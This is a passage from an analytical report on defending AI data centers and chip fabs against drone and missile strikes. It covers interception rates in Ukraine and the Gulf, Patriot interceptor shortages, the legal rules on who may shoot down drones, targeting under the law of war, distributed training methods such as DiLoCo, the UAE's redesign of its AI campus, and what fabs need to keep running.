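| Ukraine, October | Jet-powered drones | 66% | Ukrainian military |
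| Ukraine, October | Ordinary Shaheds | 89% | Ukrainian military |
| Ukraine, September to November | Ballistic and hypersonic missiles | 26 of about 331 (8%) | Air force (kills), Frontline Data Lab (launches) |

An interception rate may not count every failure. Of the 14 ballistic missiles that defenders in the UAE didn't intercept, 13 fell into the sea and one landed on UAE territory. Drones did more damage. By March 3, 57 had come down inside the country, and some had hit two Amazon data centers. Researchers writing for Georgia Tech suggest that the sites may have been targets of opportunity because they were large, fragile and had no air defenses of their own. RUSI's view that Iran chose them deliberately could also be right, since a deliberate attacker would look for the same qualities.

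Bahrain stopped 71 percent of drones and 86 percent of missiles, according to Asianet Newsable, which warns that the Gulf states' data vary too much for close comparison. A larger share of drones than missiles got through, probably because radar has trouble finding drones at low altitude and because the Gulf states, as Krieg observed, were saving their best interceptors for ballistic missiles.

The UAE stopped publishing interception rates after about ten days. By March 29 it reported only that it had "dealt with" 414 ballistic missiles, 15 cruise missiles and 1,914 drones, according to Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تتعامل مع 16 صاروخاً باليستياً و42 طائرةً مسيّرة اليوم* (2026). An analyst at the American Enterprise Institute thought the ministry wanted to stop telling Iran how many interceptors it had used. The rate may also have fallen. In June, the head of the Gulf Cooperation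 Council said the region had intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones, according to Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026), but the rate can't be calculated without the number launched.

In Ukraine, the interception rate changed within months as each side adapted. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine built more than 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, and that by May 2026 they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russia then switched to jet-powered drones, which most interceptors were too slow to catch. It launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July.

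Ukraine stopped about 55 percent of jet drones in September. The rate rose to 66 percent in October (Armed Forces of Ukraine, *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*) and 77 percent in the last full week of November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). On December 6, Commander-in-chief Mykhailo Drapatyi put it at 80 percent or more (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). F-16 fighters made 40 percent of those kills, and they were short of air-to-air missiles. Even at 80 percent, an average of four out of 20 jet drones attacking a site would get through.

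Drapatyi also said that Ukraine stops 95 to 100 percent of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather. That is higher than the military's 89 percent for October, so it may describe nights with better results. Counting decoys can also distort the totals. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 4,455 kills of ordinary Shaheds and decoys together. The military's separate count implies that only about 2,170 of them were Shaheds, so roughly half were decoys, cheap drones that may have carried no warhead.

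Independent tallies also have problems. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) counts at least 159 missiles launched at Ukraine in November but at least 194 shot down, so at least one of those numbers must be incomplete. Its drone figures are more plausible, with 5,284 of 6,421 shot down, or 82 percent.

A defense that worked against Russian drones in May no longer worked well in July. A data center may operate for decades, so an owner who buys interceptor drones has to keep replacing them with newer models.

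### The shortage of Patriot interceptors

The Gulf states stopped more than nine in ten ballistic missiles, while Ukraine stopped fewer than one in ten that autumn. Most of the gap comes from supply, though Russian missiles may also be harder to hit. Patriot is the only system in Ukraine that can stop Russia's main ballistic missile, according to Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026), and many launchers were empty. NPR's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukraine shot down one of 27 ballistic missiles on August 1, which President Zelensky blamed on a lack of interceptors.

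Zelensky said Ukraine received 12 Patriot interceptors a month in 2026 but needed 150 (The New Voice of Ukraine, *U.S. supplied Ukraine with just 12 Patriot interceptor missiles per month*, 2026). At the autumn rate of about 120 incoming ballistic and hypersonic missiles a month, even 150 interceptors would have allowed little more than one per missile. The supply was also uncertain because the Pentagon reportedly delayed delivery of about 60 interceptors, some of which European countries had already paid for.

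The war with Iran used up much of the world's stock of interceptors. In its first four days, the United States and its partners fired an estimated 225 Patriot missiles a day, according to FPRI (2026), an American foreign policy think tank. The factory made 1.7 a day, so those four days consumed about 17 months of production. By March 30, the Gulf campaign had used at least 2,400 interceptors of all kinds, close to the Gulf states' known prewar stocks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026).

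By late July, the United States had 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left, about a third of its prewar stock, and 234 to 278 of its 452 THAAD interceptors, according to CSIS estimates reported by Stars and Stripes (2026). The true numbers are secret. The Pentagon says it still has a deep arsenal, but a US defense official and a NATO official called the shortage in Europe "beyond critical" (Associated Press, *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical' due to Iran war*, 2026).

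New production won't fill the gap soon. Lockheed Martin delivered 620 PAC-3 MSEs in 2025 and plans to reach about 2,000 a year (Lockheed Martin 2026), which the Associated Press expects by the end of 2030. Cancian and Park estimate in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* that the United States will need at least three years to return to its prewar stock. The United States shares the output with 17 other countries, and the 3,203 missiles in its latest budget request would only start to arrive in May 2029. Lockheed has also announced the PAC-3 ACE, an interceptor for less than half the price of an MSE, which could help in the 2030s if the company can build it in large numbers.

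An AI company that wanted its own Patriot cover would compete with Ukraine, the Gulf states and the US military for the same few hundred missiles a year. No government is likely to put a data center ahead of its cities and air bases. For the rest of this decade, an owner who fears ballistic missiles has more reason to spend on burial or on capacity elsewhere than on Patriot.

### The Yandex sites

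Russia had air defenses near the Yandex data centers that Ukraine hit in October, and ABC News reported that it was not immediately clear why they failed. The most likely explanation, given by Nick Reiners of Eurasia Group, is that Russia doesn't have enough air defense for such a large country. It was defending refineries, warehouses, air bases and cities at the same time. Ukraine hit all three sites within four days, which left little time to move defenses from elsewhere.

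Ukraine launched so many drones that some would have gotten through in any case. Russia claimed to have destroyed 15,848 of them in November, according to Owl Insight's count of its announcements. Russia doesn't publish how many got through, so nobody can check its interception rate. But if it stopped 95 percent, about 830 drones would have reached their targets or crashed near them.

### Attacks from inside the country

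Most air defenses face a border or a coast. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine bypassed Russia's by launching 117 small drones from trucks parked near several air bases, including some bases thousands of kilometers from the front. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and half of those were destroyed. The bombers were parked in the open, so even small warheads could wreck them.

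The same method could work against a data center in a country at peace. According to Bisnow, an FPRI report describes a ballistic missile attack on American data centers as unlikely but drone strikes far from any front as a serious and imminent threat. "Imminent" overstates the evidence, since nobody had yet attacked an American data center this way, but the method requires neither long-range weapons nor a nearby border.

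Patriot batteries are almost useless against drones that take off a few kilometers away, so the site needs its own sensors and short-range weapons. Keeping one five-person crew on duty around the clock takes about 25 people, and they may wait years for an attack. Mesh over the cooling equipment is much cheaper and is always in place. Police and intelligence services may also find the drones before anyone launches them.

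### Who may shoot

In the United States, a data center owner is allowed to detect a hostile drone but not to stop it. Ernst explains that only the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and a few other designated bodies may jam drones, take over their navigation or shoot them down. Others are barred because the law treats drones as aircraft and because jammers can also disrupt phones, emergency radios and passenger planes. A company that detects an approaching drone therefore has to call one of the authorized bodies, which will probably arrive too late.

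In December 2025, Congress loosened the rules somewhat with the SAFER SKIES Act, which allowed trained state and local police to stop threatening drones. That power had been almost entirely federal. Ernst still expects it to take years before most police forces can use it. A separate Federal Aviation Administration proposal, open for comment until July 6, 2026, would let owners of critical infrastructure apply for flight restrictions over their sites. A restriction wouldn't deter an enemy or allow the owner to shoot at drones, but it would make threats easier to identify because fewer harmless drones would be in the air.

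Russia has gone further and recently lifted a ban on selling such technology to private companies, according to Alexei Lukatsky of the security firm Positive Technologies in state-run Vesti's *ЦОДы под прицелом* (2026). He said that companies had no staff trained to use it and that data centers were still protecting themselves mainly with metal grilles. He expects companies to add jammers and anti-drone guns, which are expensive, but doubts that private defenses could stop missiles.

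In late 2025, Ukraine's government began an experiment that lets firms running critical infrastructure form their own air defense teams under the air force's command system. The company supplies people and money, and the air force, which knows where its own aircraft are, decides when the teams may fire. This looks like the best model for data centers, but it is easier to accept in a country under nightly attack than in one at peace, where stray bullets and falling drones endanger the neighbors more than an enemy does.

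Startups are already preparing to sell drone defenses to data centers. Impact Drones, a San Francisco company, plans to keep interceptor drones in sealed containers on the customer's land, where sensors would launch them automatically when a threat appears. According to ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026), the company offers a quadcopter for slow, low targets and a jet-powered model for fast ones, and hoped to begin trial deliveries in the third quarter of 2026. A private American data center could not legally use either model on its own authority. Automatic launch also leaves less time to identify targets, and even trained crews made serious identification errors over Kuwait.

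### Military customers and the law of war

Under the law of war, an attacker may strike only military objectives. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) defines these as objects that "make an effective contribution to military action" and whose destruction, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States and Iran have not ratified it, but most lawyers regard this definition as binding on all states.

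Iran argues that American data centers in the Gulf meet that definition. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence functions, according to Fortune (2026). CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that in March an Iranian outlet listed 29 technology sites as "legitimate" targets. Some Western writers accept part of the reasoning. Balents (2026) argues that a data center can no longer count as neutral once its work has military significance, and The Strategist's *Cloud to ground* (2026) notes that commercial data centers now support systems that help armed forces choose targets.

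Having a military customer somewhere in a company's cloud arguably doesn't make every building a target. The attacker has to show that the specific site contributes to military action and that destroying it would bring a military advantage. That advantage may be close to zero if the armed forces can move their work to another region within minutes. The attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians, which could be severe if banks, hospitals and emergency services use the same servers.

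Iran's own explanation weakens its case. Its Fars News Agency said Iran struck the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target before attacking it, so striking a building to find out what it does would be unlawful. AWS declined to comment, and it is not publicly known whether the site was running any military work. Such secrecy also makes it harder for the company to prove that a site was civilian.

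The United States would have some difficulty making the opposing argument, because its own military manual counts objects that help the enemy sustain the war as targets, not only those that help it fight. Under that standard, a data center that supports a country's main industries might qualify even if it had no military customers. Many other states and legal scholars reject this standard as too broad.

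A Patriot battery beside a data center is clearly a military objective, and an army gun on the roof most likely is too. Defending a civilian building doesn't change what the building does, and an attacker would still have to limit the harm to it while striking the gun. But the attacker could argue that the owner has turned the whole campus into a defended military position. The protocol allows weapons at dams and nuclear power stations without making those weapons targets, as long as they serve only to defend the site. It has no such exception for data centers, so both positions can be argued.

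Private guards who shoot at enemy drones take a personal legal risk. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and shooting down a military drone may count as doing so. Guards who defend themselves or others against an unlawful attack have a good argument that their actions don't count, but they can't always know whether an attack is lawful. Ukraine's arrangement makes it clearer who commands the guards, but it also ties them more closely to the armed forces.

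Serving military customers seems much more likely than having air defenses to make a data center a lawful target. An owner can lower that risk by keeping military work in separate buildings, ideally at separate sites. Emily Harding of CSIS doubts that Iran or Russia would care about such distinctions, and the strikes of 2026 support her view.

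## Spreading computing across many sites

Burial, concrete and air defense protect a single site. An owner can also divide the same computing among several sites, so that if an enemy destroys one, the others can keep working. How well this works depends on the workload, because some AI work is hard to divide among distant sites.

### Running a model and training one

Answering users' questions is easy to spread across many sites because a small group of chips can answer each one without communicating with chips elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns during training) takes up 2 terabytes if each parameter takes two bytes. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) puts the pooled memory of a 72-chip rack at more than 14 terabytes, so one rack can hold the whole model. A company can keep copies in many cities and send each question to a site with spare capacity. Distance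 hardly matters because users already wait seconds for an answer, and the signal crosses a continent in a few hundredths of a second.

If an attack destroys one site, its users can move to the others, as long as those have spare chips and the users are still online. Yandex's cloud ran short of spare capacity after the third Ukrainian strike.

Training is harder to divide because all the chips are changing the same model. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, company executive Mark Russinovich explains that each chip works on a slice of the training data and then has to share its results with all the others so they can update the model together. If one part of the process is slow, the other chips sit idle.

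Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores, includes work that falls between these two cases. The chips that generate the attempts need a recent copy of the model but not constant contact with one another. This work takes up a growing part of training, which makes training easier to spread across several sites.

### Why training has favored one site

Engineers combine several ways of dividing a training run. In tensor parallelism, a group of chips shares a single calculation. In pipeline parallelism, each group handles some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. In data parallelism, each group trains a complete copy of the model on different data.

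Tensor parallelism requires chips to exchange data many times in every training step, so they have to be close together. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometer of fiber and 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers, while a hop between servers in the same data center can take less than one microsecond. Pipeline parallelism exchanges data less often, but *PowerScale* (2026) still describes it as inefficient and brittle over an ordinary long-distance network. *GeoPipe* (2025) tries to make it work with a dedicated optical network linking 64 Huawei chips in three data centers. Most plans for distant sites use data parallelism between the sites and keep tensor and pipeline parallelism inside each one.

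Companies try to keep chips close together. Microsoft built its newest AI data centers with two stories to shorten the cables. Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio links hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings at one location. It should eventually have about a million, all working in sync.

But running that many chips in lockstep is fragile even in peacetime. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta got more than 85 percent useful time from its chips in the main phase of training its latest model, and that recent improvements raised the average time between interruptions to more than 54,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a single job on a million chips would stop about every three minutes. Companies therefore have a strong reason, apart from war, to make chips less dependent on one another.

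### Training across sites, step by step

Suppose two sites each have a copy of the same trillion-parameter model. In each training step, each site processes its own share of the data and calculates a gradient, which is a proposed change to every parameter. The sites send their gradients to each other over fiber, average the two and apply the result. Both then have the same updated model and can start the next step.

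A gradient is as large as the model if it also uses two bytes per parameter. Each site therefore sends 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Over a link that carries 10 terabits a second, this takes

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) / (10 × 10¹² bits per second) = 1.6 seconds

If the computing in each step takes five seconds and the chips wait for the exchange to finish, training takes 32 percent longer. A link of 64 terabits a second would cut the exchange to a quarter of a second and the delay to 5 percent. The operator can also avoid part of the delay by sending the first results while the chips calculate the rest. An ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits a second would be far too slow, because each exchange would take about 27 minutes.

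In this example, the amount of data matters far more than the distance, because a round trip between sites 1,000 kilometers apart adds only about 10 milliseconds. Distance matters more when the steps are short or the sites exchange data many times per step. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) simulates training on up to 8,192 chips in two data centers up to 1,000 kilometers apart. It warns that the delay over tens to hundreds of kilometers can significantly reduce the share of time the chips spend working.

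### Combining updates less often

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method from Google DeepMind, reduces the number of exchanges between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, so the copies drift apart. Each site then calculates how its copy has changed since the last exchange. The system averages these changes, applies the average to the shared model and sends the new version to every site. It also carries over part of the previous update, which Google's researchers found gives much better models than simply averaging the copies.

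If the two sites in the example exchanged data every 24 steps, the 1.6-second delay would occur once every two minutes of computing and add about 1.3 percent to the training time. A later version sends the model in fragments while the chips keep working, so the link doesn't have to carry the whole model at once.

Those versions still made every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. A central program, the synchronizer, collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, waits briefly for more, and then proceeds without the rest. A group that drops out contributes no updates until it returns, when it catches up by copying the current state from another group.

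Google tested this by simulating a system of 1.2 million chips, each of which fails on average once a year, so that one fails about every 26 seconds. With eight independent groups, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work. With conventional training, it spent 58 percent when training could continue on the remaining chips after a failure, and 27 percent when it couldn't. The resulting models were about equally good.

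The method also needs much less bandwidth between sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that in a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Models trained with it averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, while conventionally trained models averaged 64.4 percent. Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

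These models are far smaller than the trillion-parameter one in the example, and results at larger sizes are less clear. According to the company 0G, a 107-billion-parameter model trained with a related method, DiLoCoX, ended with a prediction error 7.7 percent higher than with standard training, though it trained 357 times as fast over a slow simulated link. The run was short, and 0G calls it a proof of concept. A company with enough fiber can avoid the risk of higher error by exchanging updates at every step, which gives the same model as training in one place.

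Google's simulated failures also differ from an attack because they disable random chips temporarily, while a missile may permanently destroy a whole site and the fiber running through it. If the synchronizer was at that site, the other groups could keep training for a while, but their copies of the model would diverge until the operator started a replacement synchronizer elsewhere.

### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

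Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* contains the most detailed public plan for a very large training run across many sites. The plan would put 10 gigawatts of computing next to 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometer fiber ring would connect the sites, which together would hold about 3.7 million chips.

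Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters and ordinary data parallelism, in which the sites exchange gradients after every step. Each step takes about five seconds of computing. Sending the gradients around the ring takes about 0.22 seconds over links of 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) a second, including 24 milliseconds of signal travel time. Even if the chips sat idle during each exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

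Each of these links would have 30 times the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that laying the fiber would cost $290 million and the switches another $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than half a percent of the $90 billion cost of building the data centers, and the chips would cost about $150 billion more.

The plan is a calculation, and Epoch AI doubts that these plants could really spare so much power. It also notes that the long links can fail, the software becomes more complicated and the company needs permits in many states. A future training method might need more communication than the links can carry, which would favor a single campus. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to prefer large single sites as long as they can find enough power, and to use networks of sites for projects above 10 gigawatts.

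### Linked campuses already in use

Companies have begun linking campuses anyway because they are running out of power and land at individual sites. GeekWire reports that Microsoft has connected AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart. Microsoft laid or acquired fiber for a dedicated 120,000-mile network and plans to add more sites. It says the network lets sites in different states train one model together, but hasn't published how much the distance slows training.

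OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across many sites, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Google has built groups of campuses close enough to work together. Three around Omaha are about 15 miles from each other, and a fourth is about 50 miles away. SemiAnalysis expected them to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. Smaller customers can now buy something similar. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a product that combines two data centers 83 kilometers apart into one cluster.

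Spreading data centers across several sites to get more power doesn't automatically protect them against attack. If each campus is as large as its grid connection allows, the company has several gigawatt-size targets instead of one. The company may also save money on backup equipment. Where Microsoft can get very reliable grid power, it leaves out the generators and batteries that would normally protect its AI chips against a power cut. This is sensible in peacetime but leaves a site dependent on the grid in a war.

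### What a strike costs a dispersed system

If an owner divides its computing equally among *n* sites and an attacker disables *k* of them, the owner loses *k*/*n* of its capacity. Losing one site of ten removes 10 percent of capacity, and losing three of 23 removes 13 percent. To stop all the computing in the ten-site case, an attacker would have to disable all ten sites instead of a single campus.

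Spreading computing across many sites helps mainly against attacks that disable a whole campus, for example by destroying its main substation or hitting it with many missiles on the same night. A drone that burns down one of ten halls destroys a tenth of the computing whether the halls share a campus or are in ten different cities.

Dispersal also doesn't necessarily increase the average amount that survives. Suppose each site has a 70 percent chance of surviving a war. On average, the owner keeps 70 percent of its capacity whether it has one site or splits the capacity evenly among ten. But with one site, the chance of losing everything is 30 percent. With ten sites that survive or fail independently, that chance is about six in a million, and there is a 95 percent chance that at least half survive. This matters a great deal to a government that needs some AI computing throughout a war,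 and less to a company that needs all of its chips for one enormous training run.

The sites are independent only if they don't share anything essential. A common grid, fiber route or control system can turn ten sites back into one, as this comparison shows:

| Arrangement | Lost with one site | Lost with one grid |
|---|---|---|
| One campus | 100% | 100% |
| Ten sites on one grid | 10% | 100% |
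| Ten sites, five on each of two grids | 10% | 50% |
| Ten sites with separate power supplies | 10% | 10% |

Fiber is easier to arrange so that the network survives a cut. In a ring like Epoch AI's, data can go the other way around after one cut, though more slowly. Two cuts split the ring into separate parts. Planners can more easily overlook the control systems. If a single program assigns work to all ten sites, a fault in it or a cyberattack on it can stop them all without damaging any building. Some services in Amazon's undamaged UAE zone faltered for a similar reason in March.

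Losing a site also affects training and serving differently. A service loses little if the other sites have enough spare capacity for the lost site's users. A conventional training run stops at every site until the operator removes the lost one and restarts from a saved copy of the model, and it then continues more slowly. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the other sites could keep training in the meantime.

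### The UAE's redesign

The UAE is the first country known to be reconsidering a large AI project for these reasons. The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the project in May 2025 as a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a one-gigawatt data center, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). It would cover 10 square miles (26 square kilometers) and be the largest such deployment outside the United States. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project with American partners.

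Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September 2026 that officials began reviewing the plan soon after Iran started firing missiles and drones at the Gulf states. Four of them said the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the UAE. The Straits Times, which carried the story, reports that officials are considering building some of these underground and may put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The country is mostly flat desert but has mountain ranges in the north and northeast.

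Three of the sources say the new design includes air defenses, with drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. The UAE will probably also add stronger concrete and extra backup systems. Other infrastructure in the country may change in similar ways. Warner reports that the UAE is considering underground construction at Dubai's new airport.

The first phase, a one-gigawatt, $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, will stay where it is, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Iran's armed forces threatened the cluster in a video in April. In December 2026, G42's data center company, Khazna, announced that it had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was preparing for the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

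G42 did not confirm the redesign. It told Reuters that work was going as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" to meet standards for security and resilience. That is consistent with the sources' account, since the first phase can proceed on schedule while officials redesign the rest. OpenAI reported good progress, and Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and the Emirati technology ministry did not respond.

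Reuters could not find out how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and completion date. Its sources did not say how many sites there would be or how large. All six sources were anonymous, but they included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives briefed on the discussions.

The benefit of dispersal would depend heavily on the number of sites. Keeping the first phase leaves a gigawatt, or 20 percent of the finished project, in one place. If the UAE divided the other four gigawatts equally among eight sites, losing one of them would remove 10 percent of the total. If it built only two, losing either would remove 40 percent, and the first phase would no longer be the most valuable target.

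Power may be the biggest obstacle to making the sites independent. At full capacity, the project could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Spreading the load would reduce the strain on any one part of the grid, but an attack that caused a national blackout could still stop every site without its own power supply. Every site would also be within Iran's range. The UAE could put some of the computing abroad, as Ukraine did with copies of critical data, but it would then lose some of the control and prestige of having the project at home.

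### The price of more sites

Each new site needs its own guards, technicians, permits and power connection. Keeping an air defense crew on duty around the clock at each of ten sites would take about 250 people. One Patriot battery can't cover ten sites hundreds of kilometers apart, and ten batteries would cost $11 billion. That is about 6 percent of the $190 billion that five gigawatts of data centers would cost at Epoch AI's average price. One battery for a single campus of the same capacity would cost 0.6 percent. Hardly any country could find ten spare batteries or the missiles for them.

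Dividing air defenses among sites also weakens the protection at each one. Suppose an owner has 200 interceptor drones, each with a 70 percent chance of stopping its target, and crews fire two at each attacking drone. If all the interceptors defend one campus and 100 drones attack it, about nine get through. If the interceptors are split evenly among ten sites and all 100 drones attack one of them, the crew there can engage only ten, and about 91 get through. That site is almost certainly lost, but it holds only a tenth of the chips. On the single campus, nine hits might destroy a few halls or, with worse luck, the equipment that supplies all of them. Dispersal is therefore the better choice if the defender expects its air defenses to fail, but the worse one if they are strong enough to protect a single site.

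Each site in a data-parallel run needs a complete copy of the model, so adding sites also gives a rival more buildings, staff and networks through which to try to steal it.

An owner with more sites needs less spare computing to keep all its services running after losing one. With two sites, it has to buy twice as much computing as it uses, but with ten it has to buy only 11 percent more. Smaller power connections may also be quicker to get, since American requests for more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI. A company that already planned to build several campuses to get power can add protection cheaply, mainly by making sure they don't depend on the same grid or control system. A company that could have built everything in one good location pays much more for the same protection.

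### China's Third Front

China's Third Front, the largest attempt to protect an economy by dispersal, shows how expensive a poor choice of sites can be. In 1964, China's leaders began moving industry from the coast and the northeast to the mountainous interior because they feared war with the United States. Later they also feared war with the Soviet Union. Officials told planners to put factories near mountains, scatter them and hide them, sometimes in caves. One truck maker spread its workshops through a series of valleys in Hubei province.

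China's Third Front program cost about 205 billion yuan between 1964 and 1980, nearly 40 percent of the country's investment in basic construction. The economist Barry Naughton, in *The Third Front* (1988), estimated that it left China's industrial output 10 to 15 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, a rough figure because it depends on what China would have built instead. A government survey in the 1980s covered 1,945 of the larger factories and research institutes and judged 48 percent successful. Another 45 percent worked below their potential because of poor transport, energy supplies, equipment or management, and 7 percent could not continue because their locations or prospects were so bad. The program brought lasting industry to some poor regions. Nobody attacked the factories, so we can't measure how much it would have saved in a war.

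Much of the Third Front's cost came from putting factories in remote places, not from having many of them. A truck factory in the mountains needs roads and railways to bring in steel and take out trucks, and heavy parts have to move between its workshops. A data center needs deliveries mainly while workers are building it or replacing chips, and it sends its product out by fiber. Ten data centers near strong power lines should therefore lose far less efficiency than the Third Front factories did, and Epoch AI's estimate of at most 5 percent for training is more relevant to them. Ten data centers in remote valleys would repeat part of China's mistake, because each would need new power lines, roads and fiber.

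## Protecting chip fabs

A fab is harder to protect than a data center because almost all its work has to happen under one roof, in very clean air and without interruption. A company can divide computing among distant sites and lose only a few percent of the speed, but a chip production line divided the same way would probably produce few working chips.

### What a fab needs

A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so the machines stand in a cleanroom, where fans constantly push filtered air down from the ceiling. Tsybulska's *Ukraine used Storm Shadow to strike Russia's most irreplaceable weapons factory* gives a limit of 10 particles of 0.1 micrometers per cubic meter of air, the standard for the strictest class of cleanroom. Some of TSMC's buildings have about 58,000 square meters of cleanroom, nearly 50% more than the floor area of the hall for a gigawatt of AI racks.

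The machines that print circuits usually need a floor that moves no faster than about three micrometers a second, roughly a thirtieth of what a person can feel. They also need very steady power. Manufacturers typically design chipmaking equipment to keep running when the voltage drops to half its normal level for a fifth of a second, but a longer drop may stop it. If a stoppage leaves a wafer in a furnace too long, the wafer has to be scrapped, whereas an AI company can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy.

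A large fab may use 38,000 cubic meters of water a day, about as much as cooling towers evaporate for a gigawatt of computing, and most of it must first pass through a purification plant. The fab also needs a constant supply of nitrogen and dozens of other gases, some of which are toxic or can catch fire in air. *No Permits No Fabs*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET research center, also lists skilled workers, good transport, room for suppliers nearby and large plots of land free of earthquakes as requirements.

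A leading-edge wafer goes through a thousand or more steps and returns to some of the same machines dozens of times, so small errors compound. If each of 1,000 steps leaves 99.99 percent of the chips undamaged, about 90 percent work at the end (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), compared with about 37 percent if each step leaves 99.9 percent undamaged. Engineers can spend years getting a new fab to the higher yield.

### Burial, hardening and splitting

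| Requirement | Burial | Hardening | Splitting among sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large cleanroom | Only as several linked caverns | Possible, with a huge roof to cover | Each site needs its own |
| Little vibration | Rock is quiet, except during an attack | Heavy floors already help | No obstacle |
| Steady power | Lines and substation stay outside | Concrete around transformers | Sites can use different grids |
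| Pure water and gases | Difficult, because tunnels trap leaks | Possible for tanks and pipes | Each site needs its own plants |
| A thousand or more steps | No obstacle | No obstacle | Only by building complete fabs |
| Years to build and qualify | Adds years | Adds little to a new fab | Years for every fab |

Burial would protect the cleanroom, and solid rock is a good foundation for sensitive machines, but the excavation would be enormous. A fab has fans above the cleanroom and floors of pumps and pipes below it, so it might be 25 meters high. A cavern for 58,000 square meters of cleanroom would then have about 4.5 times the volume of the hall for a gigawatt of racks. Engineers rarely dig caverns more than 30 meters wide, and even the Olympic ice hockey hall inside a mountain at Gjøvik, Norway, is 61 meters wide. An underground fab would therefore need many parallel caverns, linked by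 clean tunnels for carrying wafers.

Air and gas would be harder to manage in a buried fab than in a buried data center. A big fab has to replace several hundred cubic meters of air a second to carry away fumes, so it would need much wider shafts. A toxic leak or a fire would be far more dangerous in a tunnel than above ground, and a fab has many more people inside than a data center.

No government or company seems to have seriously proposed an underground fab. Semafor's *Corporations dig deeper using bunkers to secure data* describes growing interest in bunkers for data. Germany assembled V-2 rockets in tunnels during the Second World War, using prisoners as forced labor, but rocket assembly can tolerate more dust than chipmaking. Construction time may be the biggest obstacle. TSMC started building its first fab in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. If burial tripled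 that time, as Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate it might for a data center, the fab would take more than ten years to reach volume production. Chipmakers introduce a new generation of technology every two or three years, so the owner would have to plan the caverns for machines that nobody had designed yet.

Hardening is more realistic. At the price of the bomber shelters that Walton and Shugart describe, covering 58,000 square meters would take 29 shelters and cost about $870 million, or 4 percent of a $20 billion fab. The true cost would be higher, because a cleanroom would need a single roof, which is harder to build at that size than 29 separate arches. At an existing fab, construction would also cause dust and vibration. An owner can more easily protect outdoor equipment, such as transformers, gas tanks and the water plant, with the concrete and mesh that Ukraine uses at its substations.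 But a fab needs more kinds of outdoor equipment than a data center, and most are essential.

### Power cuts, earthquakes and an explosion

No fab in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States has ever been attacked, but accidents there give some idea of how quickly fabs fail and recover.

| Fab | What happened | Reported loss | Time to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, South Korea, December 2019 | Power cut of about a minute | Millions of dollars | Two to three days |
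| Samsung, Texas, February 2021 | Shutdown during a winter storm | About 71,000 wafers affected, worth $270 million to $360 million | About six weeks |
| TSMC, April 2024 | Earthquake off Taiwan's east coast | NT$3 billion ($90 million) after insurance | Up to three days |
| TSMC, January 2025 | Earthquake near its southern fabs | NT$5.3 billion ($160 million) after insurance | A few days |
| Intel, Israel, October 2026 | Gas cylinder explosion | About $600 million in revenue | About two weeks |

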